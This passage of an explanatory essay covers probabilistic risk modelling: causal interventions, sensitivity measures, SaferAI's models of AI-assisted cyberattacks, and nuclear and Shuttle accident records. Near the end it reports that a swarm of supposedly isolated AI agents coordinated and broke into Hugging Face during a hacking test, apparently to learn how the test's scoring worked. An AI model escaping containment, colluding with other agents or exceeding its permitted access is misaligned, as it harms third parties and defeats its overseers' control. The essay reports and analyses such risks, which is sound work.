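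This conversion is rough, and the agreement it produces isn't independent confirmation, because Froolow adapted Carlsmith's six steps, the bowtie took most of its threat rates from Carlsmith's report, and the network drew on published estimates that include his. Froolow's steps also have no deadline, which could matter a good deal, since the network's estimate rises from 5.3% to 11.2% if its deadline moves to 2100. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate from 5.1% to over 10%, a change about as large as the gap that remains between the four estimates.

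## What a simulation can show about causes, priorities and safeguards

People who want to reduce a risk need to know what would happen if they changed something. An event graph can help with that, but the calculation differs from the earlier ones and requires stronger assumptions about the arrows.

### Observing and intervening

The risk when valve A is out of action depends on why it is out of action. If an inspector finds that A has failed, the outcome probability rises to 3.7%, because the failure is evidence of the defect that also threatens B. If a technician instead disables A by hand, this is no evidence of a defect, because she could also have disabled a sound valve. B still fails with a probability of 0.14, and the outcome probability is 1.4%.

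The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave interventions their own notation to keep the two apart. P(X | A fails) is the probability of X in cases where A turns out to have failed, and P(X | do(A fails)) is its probability if someone makes A fail. To calculate the effect of the intervention, the analyst deletes every arrow into A, sets A to "failed", and leaves all other node probabilities alone. The factor P(A | C) drops out of the network's product:

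P(I, C, B, X | do(A fails)) = P(I) × P(C) × P(B | C) × P(X | I, A fails, B)

Adding up the cases in which X occurs gives 1.4%.

This is correct only if the arrow runs from C to A. In a different plant, C might be a pipe vibration that a failure of A usually sets off, and the vibration might then damage B. The arrows would run from A to C and from C to B. If A fails with a probability of 0.14, and C holds with a probability of 0.71 after a failure and 0.12 otherwise, every combination of events has the same probability as in the original graph. Nobody could tell from inspection records alone which graph is right. But in the second plant, disabling A by hand causes the vibration 71% of the time, so the outcome probability is 3.7% instead of 1.4%.

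A simulation can't settle the direction of the arrows either, since it would give the same output for both graphs. The analyst has to justify the arrows with something else, such as the order of events, a known physical mechanism, or an experiment that disables valves at randomly chosen plants. Without that justification, a model that predicts well can still lead to bad decisions. For example, if owners hire extra inspectors after trouble, plants with many inspectors will have more failures. A model fitted to those records could correctly predict where failures will happen, but someone who read its arrows as causes might dismiss the inspectors, believing this would make the plants safer.

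### Which inputs matter most

Analysts have several measures of importance, which answer different questions and can rank the same inputs differently.

A tornado chart shows how much the outcome changes when one input goes from a low value to a high one. The analyst moves each input from, say, its 5th to its 95th percentile while holding the others at their means, then draws the results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top. The chart is easy to read, but it doesn't show what happens when several inputs change together.

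Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the outcome's variance comes from each input. For independent inputs, the first-order index is

S = Var(E[P(X) | input]) / Var(P(X))

An input's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned that input's true value. For the plant, the first-order indices add up to 71%. The other 29% comes from inputs acting together, because a high probability of the initiating event matters more when the defect is also likely. The total index adds the variance from combinations involving that input. For the initiating event, the first-order index is 44% and the total index is 69%.

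The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) measures what it would be worth to learn one input exactly before making a decision:

EVPPI = min over actions of E[loss] − E[min over actions of E[loss | input]]

The plant's owner can spend $10 million on a modification that would prevent a catastrophe costing $1 billion. Without the modification, her expected loss is 0.52% of $1 billion, or $5.2 million, so she doesn't buy it. If she could learn i, the probability of the initiating event, she would buy the modification whenever i was above 0.19. There is about a 15% chance of that. On average, knowing i would save her about $610,000.

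| Input | Outcome probability at its 5th and 95th percentiles | First-order Sobol index | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the initiating event | 0.03% and 1.47% | 44% | $610,000 |
| Probability of the defect | 0.13% and 1.09% | 18% | $140,000 |
| Failure probability of one defective valve | 0.27% and 0.77% | 4.5% | almost 0 |
| Failure probability of one sound valve | 0.50% and 0.56% | under 0.1% | 0 |

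All three measures produce the same ranking here, but they lead to different advice. The failure probability of a defective valve can almost triple the risk, yet studying it alone is worth almost nothing to the owner, because it would change her decision only if it were above 0.98. The value of information also depends on the choices available. If the modification cost $60 million, even learning i would be worth nothing, because the expected loss would be only $52 million if the initiating event were certain.

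Birnbaum importance applies to events rather than uncertain inputs. It is the probability of the outcome if an event happens minus the probability if it doesn't, with everything else left as it was. It is 5.2 percentage points for the initiating event, 2.5 for the defect and 1.4 for either valve. These figures come from intervening on each event, which means setting it to happen or not. Conditioning on a valve's failure instead would give 3.7 points and wrongly rank the valve above the defect.

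The measure also doesn't show how much preventing an event would reduce the risk, because that depends on how often the event happens. Preventing the initiating event would reduce the risk by 0.52 points, and so would making either valve perfectly reliable. Eliminating the defect would reduce it by 0.50 points. The four options are almost equally effective, although their Birnbaum figures differ by a factor of nearly four.

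### Ranking nodes in an automatically drawn graph

Large graphs have too many nodes for experts to study each one closely, so researchers have tried to automate the ranking. *Automated Causal Graph Extraction and Value-of-Information Prioritization for AI Biorisk Modelling* (Marx, 2026) describes one attempt, which an independent researcher submitted to a weekend hackathon in April.

A language model read a 2024 report on US biodefence and wrote out chains of causes, each running from a source of risk through one to five intermediate events to a harm. One chain starts with exhausted stocks of protective equipment and ends with the deaths of hospital patients. Software then looked for nodes in different chains that meant the same thing, such as "bioweapon created" and "bioweapon built". One call to a language model proposed a shared label, and another scored the merger from 0 to 10. The software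 merged the nodes if the score was 8 or more and the merger would not create a loop.

A language model next estimated the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of each node's probability, and the software fitted beta distributions to them. After simulating the graph, the software ranked the nodes by Birnbaum importance, EVPPI and betweenness centrality. Betweenness centrality is the share of the shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node, so it depends only on how the nodes are connected, not on their probabilities.

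Merging nodes saves work, but it can create pathways that nobody proposed. If two chains share a node called "healthcare worker infection", the merged graph connects the causes in each chain to the consequences in the other, even if the infections are of different kinds. Marx found that centrality rose as merging continued. Because Marx had not settled on a rule for when to stop, part of a node's rank may reflect when merging stopped.

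Marx describes the pipeline's Birnbaum measure as the reduction in expected harm from switching a node off, but the formula conditions on the node's state. As with valve A, switching a node off and conditioning on its state can give different results when a common cause is present. Marx calls the work a proof of concept, admits to being unable to judge the quality of the biological chains, and recommends against basing decisions on the rankings.

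### SaferAI's models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI, a research organisation, applied similar ideas with much more human input. In December 2025 it published the method of Murray and colleagues and nine models of cyberattacks in which criminals or states use AI. Each model combines an attacker, a target and a way of attacking. The attackers range from amateurs with a budget of up to $1,000 to the most capable states. The attacks include invoice fraud, ransomware, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage.

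Every model estimates expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the probability of success and damage per success. The analysts divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. They include a tactic only if failing at it would defeat the attack, so the steps form an AND combination. When a step can succeed in several ways, they use an OR gate if the attacker can try all of them and a "choice" gate if trying one rules out the others. For two independent methods with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the OR gate gives 0.7, while the choice gate gives at most 0.5.

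*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives a full set of inputs for one model, in which criminal groups of about ten people attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware. They break in through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steal data, encrypt the firm's files and demand payment. Without AI, the estimates are:

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
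|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Breaking into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining an administrator's powers | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Each of six later steps | 50–80% | 65–90% | 80–100% |
| Ransom, averaged over firms that pay and firms that don't | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of recovery | $0.3 million | $0.65 million | $1.5 million |

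The most likely values for the nine steps multiply to 6.4%. Total damage is then 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Many of these inputs combine several rough estimates. The analysts arrived at ten groups by starting with about 700 criminal affiliates, who use ransomware that others have written. They assumed that 200 of these are groups of about ten people, that 40% of the groups target firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of the groups that remain break in through software flaws. They estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and chose 200.

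Next, the analysts made the uncertain factors depend on how well an AI performs on one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Each benchmark score is a node in the Bayesian network, with arrows to the factors that depend on it. The analysts compared the baseline with two levels of AI, the best systems of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that can do every task in both benchmarks. They assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't respond with new measures.

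SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate the factors, for this ransomware model only. Each expert estimated ten factors for each of five benchmark tasks, 50 estimates in all, and revised them after a discussion. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was only a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same value for every task, from the easiest to the hardest. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the roles of five specialists, also generated estimates for all nine models.

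With the language model's estimates, 100,000 rounds of simulation gave these results for the ransomware model:

| Result | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability, best AI of October 2025 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Success probability, AI that does every task | 1.3% | 4.4% | 18% |
| Yearly damage, best AI of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
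| Yearly damage, AI that does every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million figure is not directly comparable with the $102 million baseline, so their closeness does not show that current AI makes no difference. The baseline is the product of the inputs' most likely values, while $103 million is the most likely value of a simulated product, which is usually much lower when the inputs are widely spread. Calculating both AI levels the same way as the baseline gives about $260 million for the AI of October 2025 and $590 million for the stronger one, or 2.5 and 5.7 times the baseline. This comparison is still rough because it ignores the spread of the inputs. The paper instead compares the means of the simulated results.

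On that measure, the AI of October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models, most of all for invoice fraud by amateurs. It lowered expected damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. One reason given in the language model's explanations was that AI tools might slow attackers down or mislead them. But the analysts also found a flaw in the comparison. The baseline estimates often had a long upper tail, and the language model replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones.

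The mean of a PERT distribution can fall even when its most likely value rises. In an invented example, the number of attackers without AI has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If the corresponding values with AI are 5, 12 and 25, the mean falls to 13.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also divides the change in risk among the four factors using Shapley values, a method for sharing a total fairly among its contributors. Because the factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. If one factor doubles and another quadruples, they account for one third and two thirds of the eightfold rise. No factor dominated across the nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Borgonovo's delta measures how far the whole distribution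 of damage shifts when an analyst fixes one factor. By that measure, all four contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

The arrows from the benchmark nodes represent evidence, not causation. A high score is evidence of skill that helps an attacker, but the score itself doesn't cause damage. Training a model on the benchmark's answers would raise its score without making it much more dangerous, and training it to fail the benchmark wouldn't make it safe. The network can therefore predict damage from a score that reflects the model's skill, but it can't predict the effect of changing the score itself.

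### When a comparison is more reliable than a level

SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but think, with good reason, that the results can help with "relative and directional analysis" such as setting priorities. For the AI of October 2025, the 95th percentile of yearly damage is about 200 times the 5th, so the amount of damage is very uncertain. But if there are actually 40 criminal groups instead of 10, damage is four times as high both with and without AI, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

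The ransomware model contains a likely error of this kind. The analysts estimated from past cases that a group carries out about 35 successful attacks a year, but the model's 200 attempts, each with a 6.4% chance of success, give only 13. If 35 is right, the baseline damage is too low by a factor of 2.7. The estimated effect of AI could still be correct if AI multiplies the number of successful attacks by the same factor in both cases.

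How much a comparison gains depends on how closely the two errors are related. If two estimates are lognormal, each uncertain by a factor k, and their errors have a correlation of ρ on the log scale, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of

k^√(2(1 − ρ))

If two levels are each uncertain by a factor of k = 10, their ratio is uncertain by a factor of 2.8 when the correlation between their errors is 0.9, 10 when it is 0.5, and 26 when the errors are independent. A comparison is therefore more reliable than a level only if the correlation is above 0.5. Comparing one ransomware model with and without AI may meet that condition, but comparing ransomware with espionage probably doesn't, because the analysts estimated attackers, attempts and damage separately for each.

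For shared errors to cancel, a simulation also has to use the same draw for anything that is the same in both cases. The paper's error bars instead show the spread of damage with AI divided by the mean baseline, so they include uncertainty that should cancel and leave out uncertainty about the baseline.

Even the estimated ratio varied greatly with who made the estimates. The human experts' estimates of how much AI would increase ransomware damage were much higher than the language model's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. If its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were all 70% too low, their product would be too low by a factor of 37. These errors are in the estimates of what AI changes, so they don't cancel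 in the ratio.

An omitted pathway can also reverse a ranking of safeguards. At the plant, a third valve would reduce the modelled risk from 0.52% to 0.25%, while a stronger vessel would appear useless. If there is also a 1% chance of an earthquake that cracks the vessel, the third valve reduces the risk from 1.51% to 1.25%. That is almost the same reduction in percentage points, but less than a fifth of the total risk instead of about half. A vessel strong enough to halve the earthquake risk would reduce the total more, from 1.51% to 1.02%.

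The ransomware model has a similar gap, because it includes only groups that break in through software flaws. Halving their chance of breaking in would halve the modelled damage, but some groups could switch to stolen passwords. In a survey cited in the paper, stolen passwords were about as common a way in as software flaws. Network builders can add a small "leak" probability to cover routes they haven't modelled, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.

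A defence can reduce risk by less than a simulation predicts, even when every attacker uses the modelled route. In an invented case, half of all attackers are skilled and half are not. Skilled attackers break in 90% of the time, and 80% of those who break in finish the attack. For unskilled attackers, the figures are 30% and 20%. Overall, 60% of attackers break in and 65% of those finish, so 39% of attacks succeed. A new defence stops every unskilled attacker but no skilled ones, which lowers the share who break in to 45%. An analyst who still uses 65% for the next step predicts that 29% of attacks will succeed. The correct figure is 36%, because everyone who still breaks in is skilled and 80% of them finish. The defence reduces successful attacks by 8%, while the analyst expected 25%.

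This mistake would be easy to make with SaferAI's models, in which each step has a probability of success given that the previous one succeeded. According to the paper, its networks can give the overall probability of success but don't support some other calculations, such as the probability of one step given another. To predict the defence's effect, the analyst would need a node for skill with arrows to both steps.

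People can test comparisons without knowing the exact level of harm. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions in advance for experiments that compare attackers with and without AI. They also say one of their models predicts a large rise in ransomware attacks per group once AI can do every BountyBench task, a rise that security companies should be able to see in their records. But AI systems, defences and criminal habits all change at the same time, so those records alone wouldn't show that AI caused the rise.

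## How such models have fared against experience

These methods have been tested longest on nuclear reactors. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the first full probabilistic assessment of a reactor under Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the plan persuaded Stephen Hanauer, a safety expert at the commission, but he still wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

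### The Reactor Safety Study and its error bounds

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated the probability of a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts, at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. For 100 reactors, that means one core melt every 200 years on average. The study gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way, so its estimate for a core melt ranges from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

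Experience at the time could hardly test this. The study noted that similar commercial reactors had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. If the yearly probability is p, the chance of n years without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 200 reactor-years and no core melt, the upper bound is 1.5% a year, about 300 times the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. To bring the bound down to that estimate, the industry would have needed about 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt.

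The NRC then asked a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that the study had understated its error bounds, in general "greatly", but could not say by how much.

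The committee had found mistakes in both directions, and nobody could work out their net effect. The study's estimate would be too low if, as the committee suspected, fires and earthquakes add more to the risk than the "almost nothing" the study concluded. Its inadequate treatment of common causes would also lower the estimate. But the study used cautious regulatory assumptions throughout and gave operators no credit for improvising, as they had done during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and both choices would make the estimate too high.

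In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary, the part that most people had read. The summary had put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the commission as saying that it also no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable.

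Reviewers more favourable to the study also faulted its error bars. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars too small by a factor of 13.

### What Three Mile Island tested

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, letting coolant escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted.

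By then, American commercial reactors had run for very roughly 450 reactor-years. At a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. At the study's upper limit of 1 in 4,000, it was 11%. The accident was therefore surprising, but not surprising enough to refute the study. If the claim that the estimate was 12 times too high applies to core melts, the accident is stronger evidence against that claim, which would put the chance well under 1%.

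The narrower the error bounds on an estimate, the less an analyst will revise it after one accident, so bounds that are too narrow also make her slow to learn from evidence. Suppose she represents the study's estimate as a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 in 20,000 and a factor of 5. One core melt in 450 reactor-years moves her median to about 1 in 8,000. With a factor of 30, the same accident would move it to about 1 in 1,700.

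The study was better at identifying causes. It had concluded that small leaks of coolant, human errors and transients (disturbances that require the reactor to shut down) contributed substantially to the risk. Six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation gave these causes enough attention. The accident combined a small leak with human error. According to the American Nuclear Society, the study regained credibility because it had identified weaknesses that contributed to the accident.

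### Counting reactor accidents

Two more accidents followed. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and in 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, where three cores melted. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, including about 3,600 in the United States. The world total is now around 20,000, and the American total is about 5,000.

| What the analyst counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year up to 2011 | Rate up to 2026 |
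|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Destroyed cores worldwide | 5 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 5,000 |

All six rates are three to seven times 1 in 20,000. The rates up to 2011 are probably too high, because stopping a count just after an accident inflates the rate.

Whether this record contradicts the 1975 estimate depends on how one counts Fukushima. At the estimated rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect one event in 20,000 reactor-years. If Fukushima counts as one event, the record contains three, and the chance of three or more is 8%. If its three reactors count separately, the record contains five, and the chance of five or more is 0.4%. But the second calculation assumes that the five cores failed independently. A single wave disabled the emergency power for all three Fukushima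 reactors, so Fukushima is closer to one event than to three.

A larger dispute is over which reactors to count. In 2012, a group led by the atmospheric chemist Jos Lelieveld divided four core meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, by 14,500 reactor-years of operation and got a rate of about 1 in 3,600 per reactor-year. Critics objected that this combines reactors that have little in common. Chernobyl's reactor had a design that the United States never used for commercial power, lacked a Western-style containment building, and exploded during a badly run test. The 1975 study covered only American water-cooled reactors. Operators have also made changes after each accident, so the early record may overstate today's risk.

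However, analysts can always find something that sets a plant apart after an accident, and if they exclude every such plant, no accident will ever count against the model. Counting only American accidents avoids most of the objections but leaves only one event. The 90% confidence interval for the American rate then runs from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. That includes the study's entire range, so even after half a century, the most relevant record can't show whether the estimate was right.

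The NRC's later study of five plants, NUREG-1150, updated the 1975 work. For four of the plants, it put the mean probability of core damage from accidents that start inside the plant at about 4 to 60 in a million per year. One of the lowest figures was for Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, whose reactors are of the same general type as those at Fukushima. The Fukushima tsunami doesn't contradict that figure, which excludes events from outside the plant, but it does show that such a figure is a poor guide to the total risk.

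### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew often enough to test some estimates within a few years. Before the loss of Challenger in January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, pointed out that at that rate NASA could have launched one every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Working engineers told him the figure was nearer 1 in 100. In the early 1980s, a review for the US Air Force had used the record of other solid-fuel rockets to put the chance of a booster failure at about 1 in 35.

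Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. By the managers' estimate, the chance of a loss by then was 0.025%. The 24 successful flights before it did not support that estimate, because they only showed, with 95% confidence, that the risk per flight was below about 12%. Columbia broke up on the 113th flight, in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts estimated the risk of each earlier flight at around 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If 1 in 10 is right, the chance of 24 successful flights in a row was only 8%, so NASA had been lucky. However, the analysts already knew about the booster seals that destroyed Challenger and the falling foam that fatally damaged Columbia, so the flight record cannot test their estimates as predictions. The estimates still describe the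 past better than the managers' figure does.

In 1990, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck modeled the risk of tile failure in the Space Shuttle's heat shield. They estimated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for some 85% of that risk, and identified debris from the fuel tank's insulation as a danger. In the Columbia accident 13 years later, foam from the tank broke a panel on the edge of the wing. The panel was part of the heat shield but wasn't a tile, so the model was only a partial success.

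### Events that have never happened

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Applying the formula for zero events to 81 years gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/81) = 0.036

If the yearly probability of nuclear war has been constant, the record so far puts its 95% upper bound at 3.6%. At that rate, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be about 97%. At a yearly probability of 0.01%, which is also compatible with the record, it would be about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war, and the risk is very unlikely to stay constant for that long.

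Analysts therefore study the steps that could lead to war, some of which have happened. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models one route, in which leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch their own missiles. Its fault tree combines how often warning systems give false alarms, how likely an alarm is to seem serious, and how likely leaders are to launch in response. The simulated yearly probability of war by this route had a mean of about 2% and a 90% range from roughly 0.02% to 7%.

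The absence of nuclear war is some evidence against the top of that range. Early-warning systems have existed since around 1960, and at 7% a year the chance of 66 years without a war is below 1%. At the mean of 2% it is 26%, and at 0.02% it is 99%, so the record rules out few values below the mean. It also isn't an entirely independent check on the model, because Barrett and his co-authors had already used the history of near misses to estimate the inputs.

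The hardest step to estimate is the last one, from a serious false alarm to a launch. Warning systems have produced enough false alarms to estimate their rate from data. But if leaders had faced only five alarms serious enough to make them consider a launch, and had never launched, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a launch after such an alarm would be 45%.

### Testing the early nodes

Reactor analysts call the early steps of an accident precursors. In 50 years, the invented plant with two valves should have about five initiating events, one near miss in which one valve fails and the other holds, and 0.26 catastrophes. If the plant had 15 initiating events instead, the analyst would know that her estimate for the first node was badly wrong, even though there was a 77% chance of seeing no catastrophe. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that analysts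 can also use a risk model to judge how serious an actual event was, such as the discovery of a broken emergency coolant pump.

People also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. There were several before the 2010 blowout at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, writes that the crew hoped a catastrophe wouldn't happen because none had happened yet. NASA had similarly seen damaged booster seals on flights that returned safely. A near miss is weak evidence about the last barrier, which held once, and much stronger evidence about the earlier ones, which all failed.

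One such precursor for AI is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) found that a swarm of the company's agents had probably carried it out between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked.

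This is relevant to nodes such as "containment fails" in Barrett and Baum's tree. Suppose an analyst thought the chance of containment failing in a given year was either 5% or 50%, and considered the two equally likely. After one failure, she should be 91% confident in the higher figure.

The incident provides much less evidence about whether people could regain control from an AI that was trying to keep it. If an analyst started with a uniform distribution for the chance of failure and counted the incident as one success, the updated distribution would have a mean of 33% and a 95th percentile of 78%. Even that would read too much into the incident, because agents that want to understand a scoring system may have no reason to resist shutdown. Two people who agree about containment but give the final step probabilities of 50% and 1% will still disagree by a factor of 50 after the incident.

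Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds the most.

Such questions can also show whether a model is well calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If 20 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, the chance that eight or fewer happen is only 0.5%. Nodes in one graph are rarely independent, so 20 of them provide less evidence than 20 independent events would. And if only the early nodes have resolved, good calibration on them doesn't guarantee good calibration on the late ones, which may require a different kind of judgement.

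### Two expert panels

When modellers can't test their results against events, they often compare them with surveys of experts. Two recent surveys seem to disagree widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The experts gave the top-ranked risk, that AI systems will have dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, reported a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 in *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

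The answers differ by a factor of about 70, but so do the questions:

| | MIT-led panel | Forecasting Research Institute's experts |
|---|---|---|
| What has to happen | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to things like democracy or privacy | over 10% of humanity dies within five years |
| Assumption about policy | no new AI-specific safeguards | none stated |
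| Average | mean | median |
| Answer | 21.5% | 0.3% |

Ten per cent of humanity is more than 800 million people, so the two death thresholds differ by a factor of about 800. The financial threshold is lower still, since Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of mass harm "that could kill millions", but an expert could have given the same estimate while considering only financial losses.

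Another question to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is closer to the MIT-led one. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, not far below 21.5%. The comparison is rough, because multiplying medians needn't give a median and 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. The MIT-led panel therefore still seems more worried, but by far less than a factor of 70.

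The choice of average matters too, since a few high answers raise a mean but barely move a median. The format of the questions could also have raised the estimates of experts who were uncertain. Each expert in the MIT-led study spread probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone who had no idea and spread it evenly would give "catastrophic" 20%. The experts' much lower averages for other risks show that they didn't all do this.

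The study's 24 answers also can't simply be added up. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading, because they did not ask about the combined probability and the risks are probably correlated. The categories overlap too, so an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under two of them. Without assumptions about dependence, one can conclude only that the experts' answers put the combined probability at 21.5% or more.

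### Why agreement with a survey proves little

A simulation result close to a survey's is weak evidence that the model works, because the two usually aren't independent. Most models of AI catastrophe get their inputs from experts, often the same people the surveys ask or people who have read the same reports.

Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps and its true probability is 1%. If experts overestimate the probability of each step by half, the model's result is 1.5³ times the true value, or about 3.4%. The same experts might also say about 3.4% if asked about the catastrophe directly. The model and the survey would then agree, but both would be wrong. Agreement shows only that the experts' answers are consistent. A clear mismatch would be more informative, because at least one set of answers must then be wrong. Sensitivity tests show how the result depends on the inputs, but not whether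 the inputs are right.

Forecasts from language models have the same weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the median of four leading models' forecasts, which in September 2026 gave a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030. That is close to the experts' 0.3%, but the models presumably had access to what experts say. For a catastrophe by 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, compared with the experts' 2%. The institute says a model had matched the best human forecasters on the institute's own benchmark by July 2026. This is evidence of skill on questions that have since been answered, but not on catastrophes decades away.

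### Should such probabilities guide policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways of estimating the probability of human extinction by AI, and they think none is reliable enough to guide policy. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but no set of past cases is similar enough. The second is to calculate the probability from theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is subjective judgement, which they regard as guesswork that looks more precise because it has a number attached.

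They add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't carry over to rare events, because exaggerating small probabilities barely worsens a forecaster's score. Suppose the right probability for each of many unrelated events is 0.1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 1%. On average, about 450 questions must resolve before the results favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. For human extinction, no one would be around to score even one resolved question.

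The critics' last objection is political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and a number from someone's intuition doesn't meet that standard. The critics prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Risk analysts have long defended assigning probabilities to events that have never happened. Paté-Cornell argues that these probabilities can come from knowledge of a system's parts. The first nuclear power plants had no operating record, but engineers could use experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines. She also points out that adjectives such as "small" make it hard to compare risks consistently, and that verbal assessments tend to mix facts with preferences and overlook dependence, so that several storms arriving together look no worse than the same storms in sequence.

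The reactor record supports Paté-Cornell on structure, because breaking the accident into parts revealed the importance of small leaks and human error before Three Mile Island. But it also supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the probabilities themselves. Experts reviewing the same study couldn't agree on whether its main number was too high or too low, even though the reactor's parts were known and there was data on many of them. The late nodes of an AI model have no equivalent of the submarine reactors. For the bounds that regulators would need, their objection is therefore stronger against AI models than it was against reactor models.

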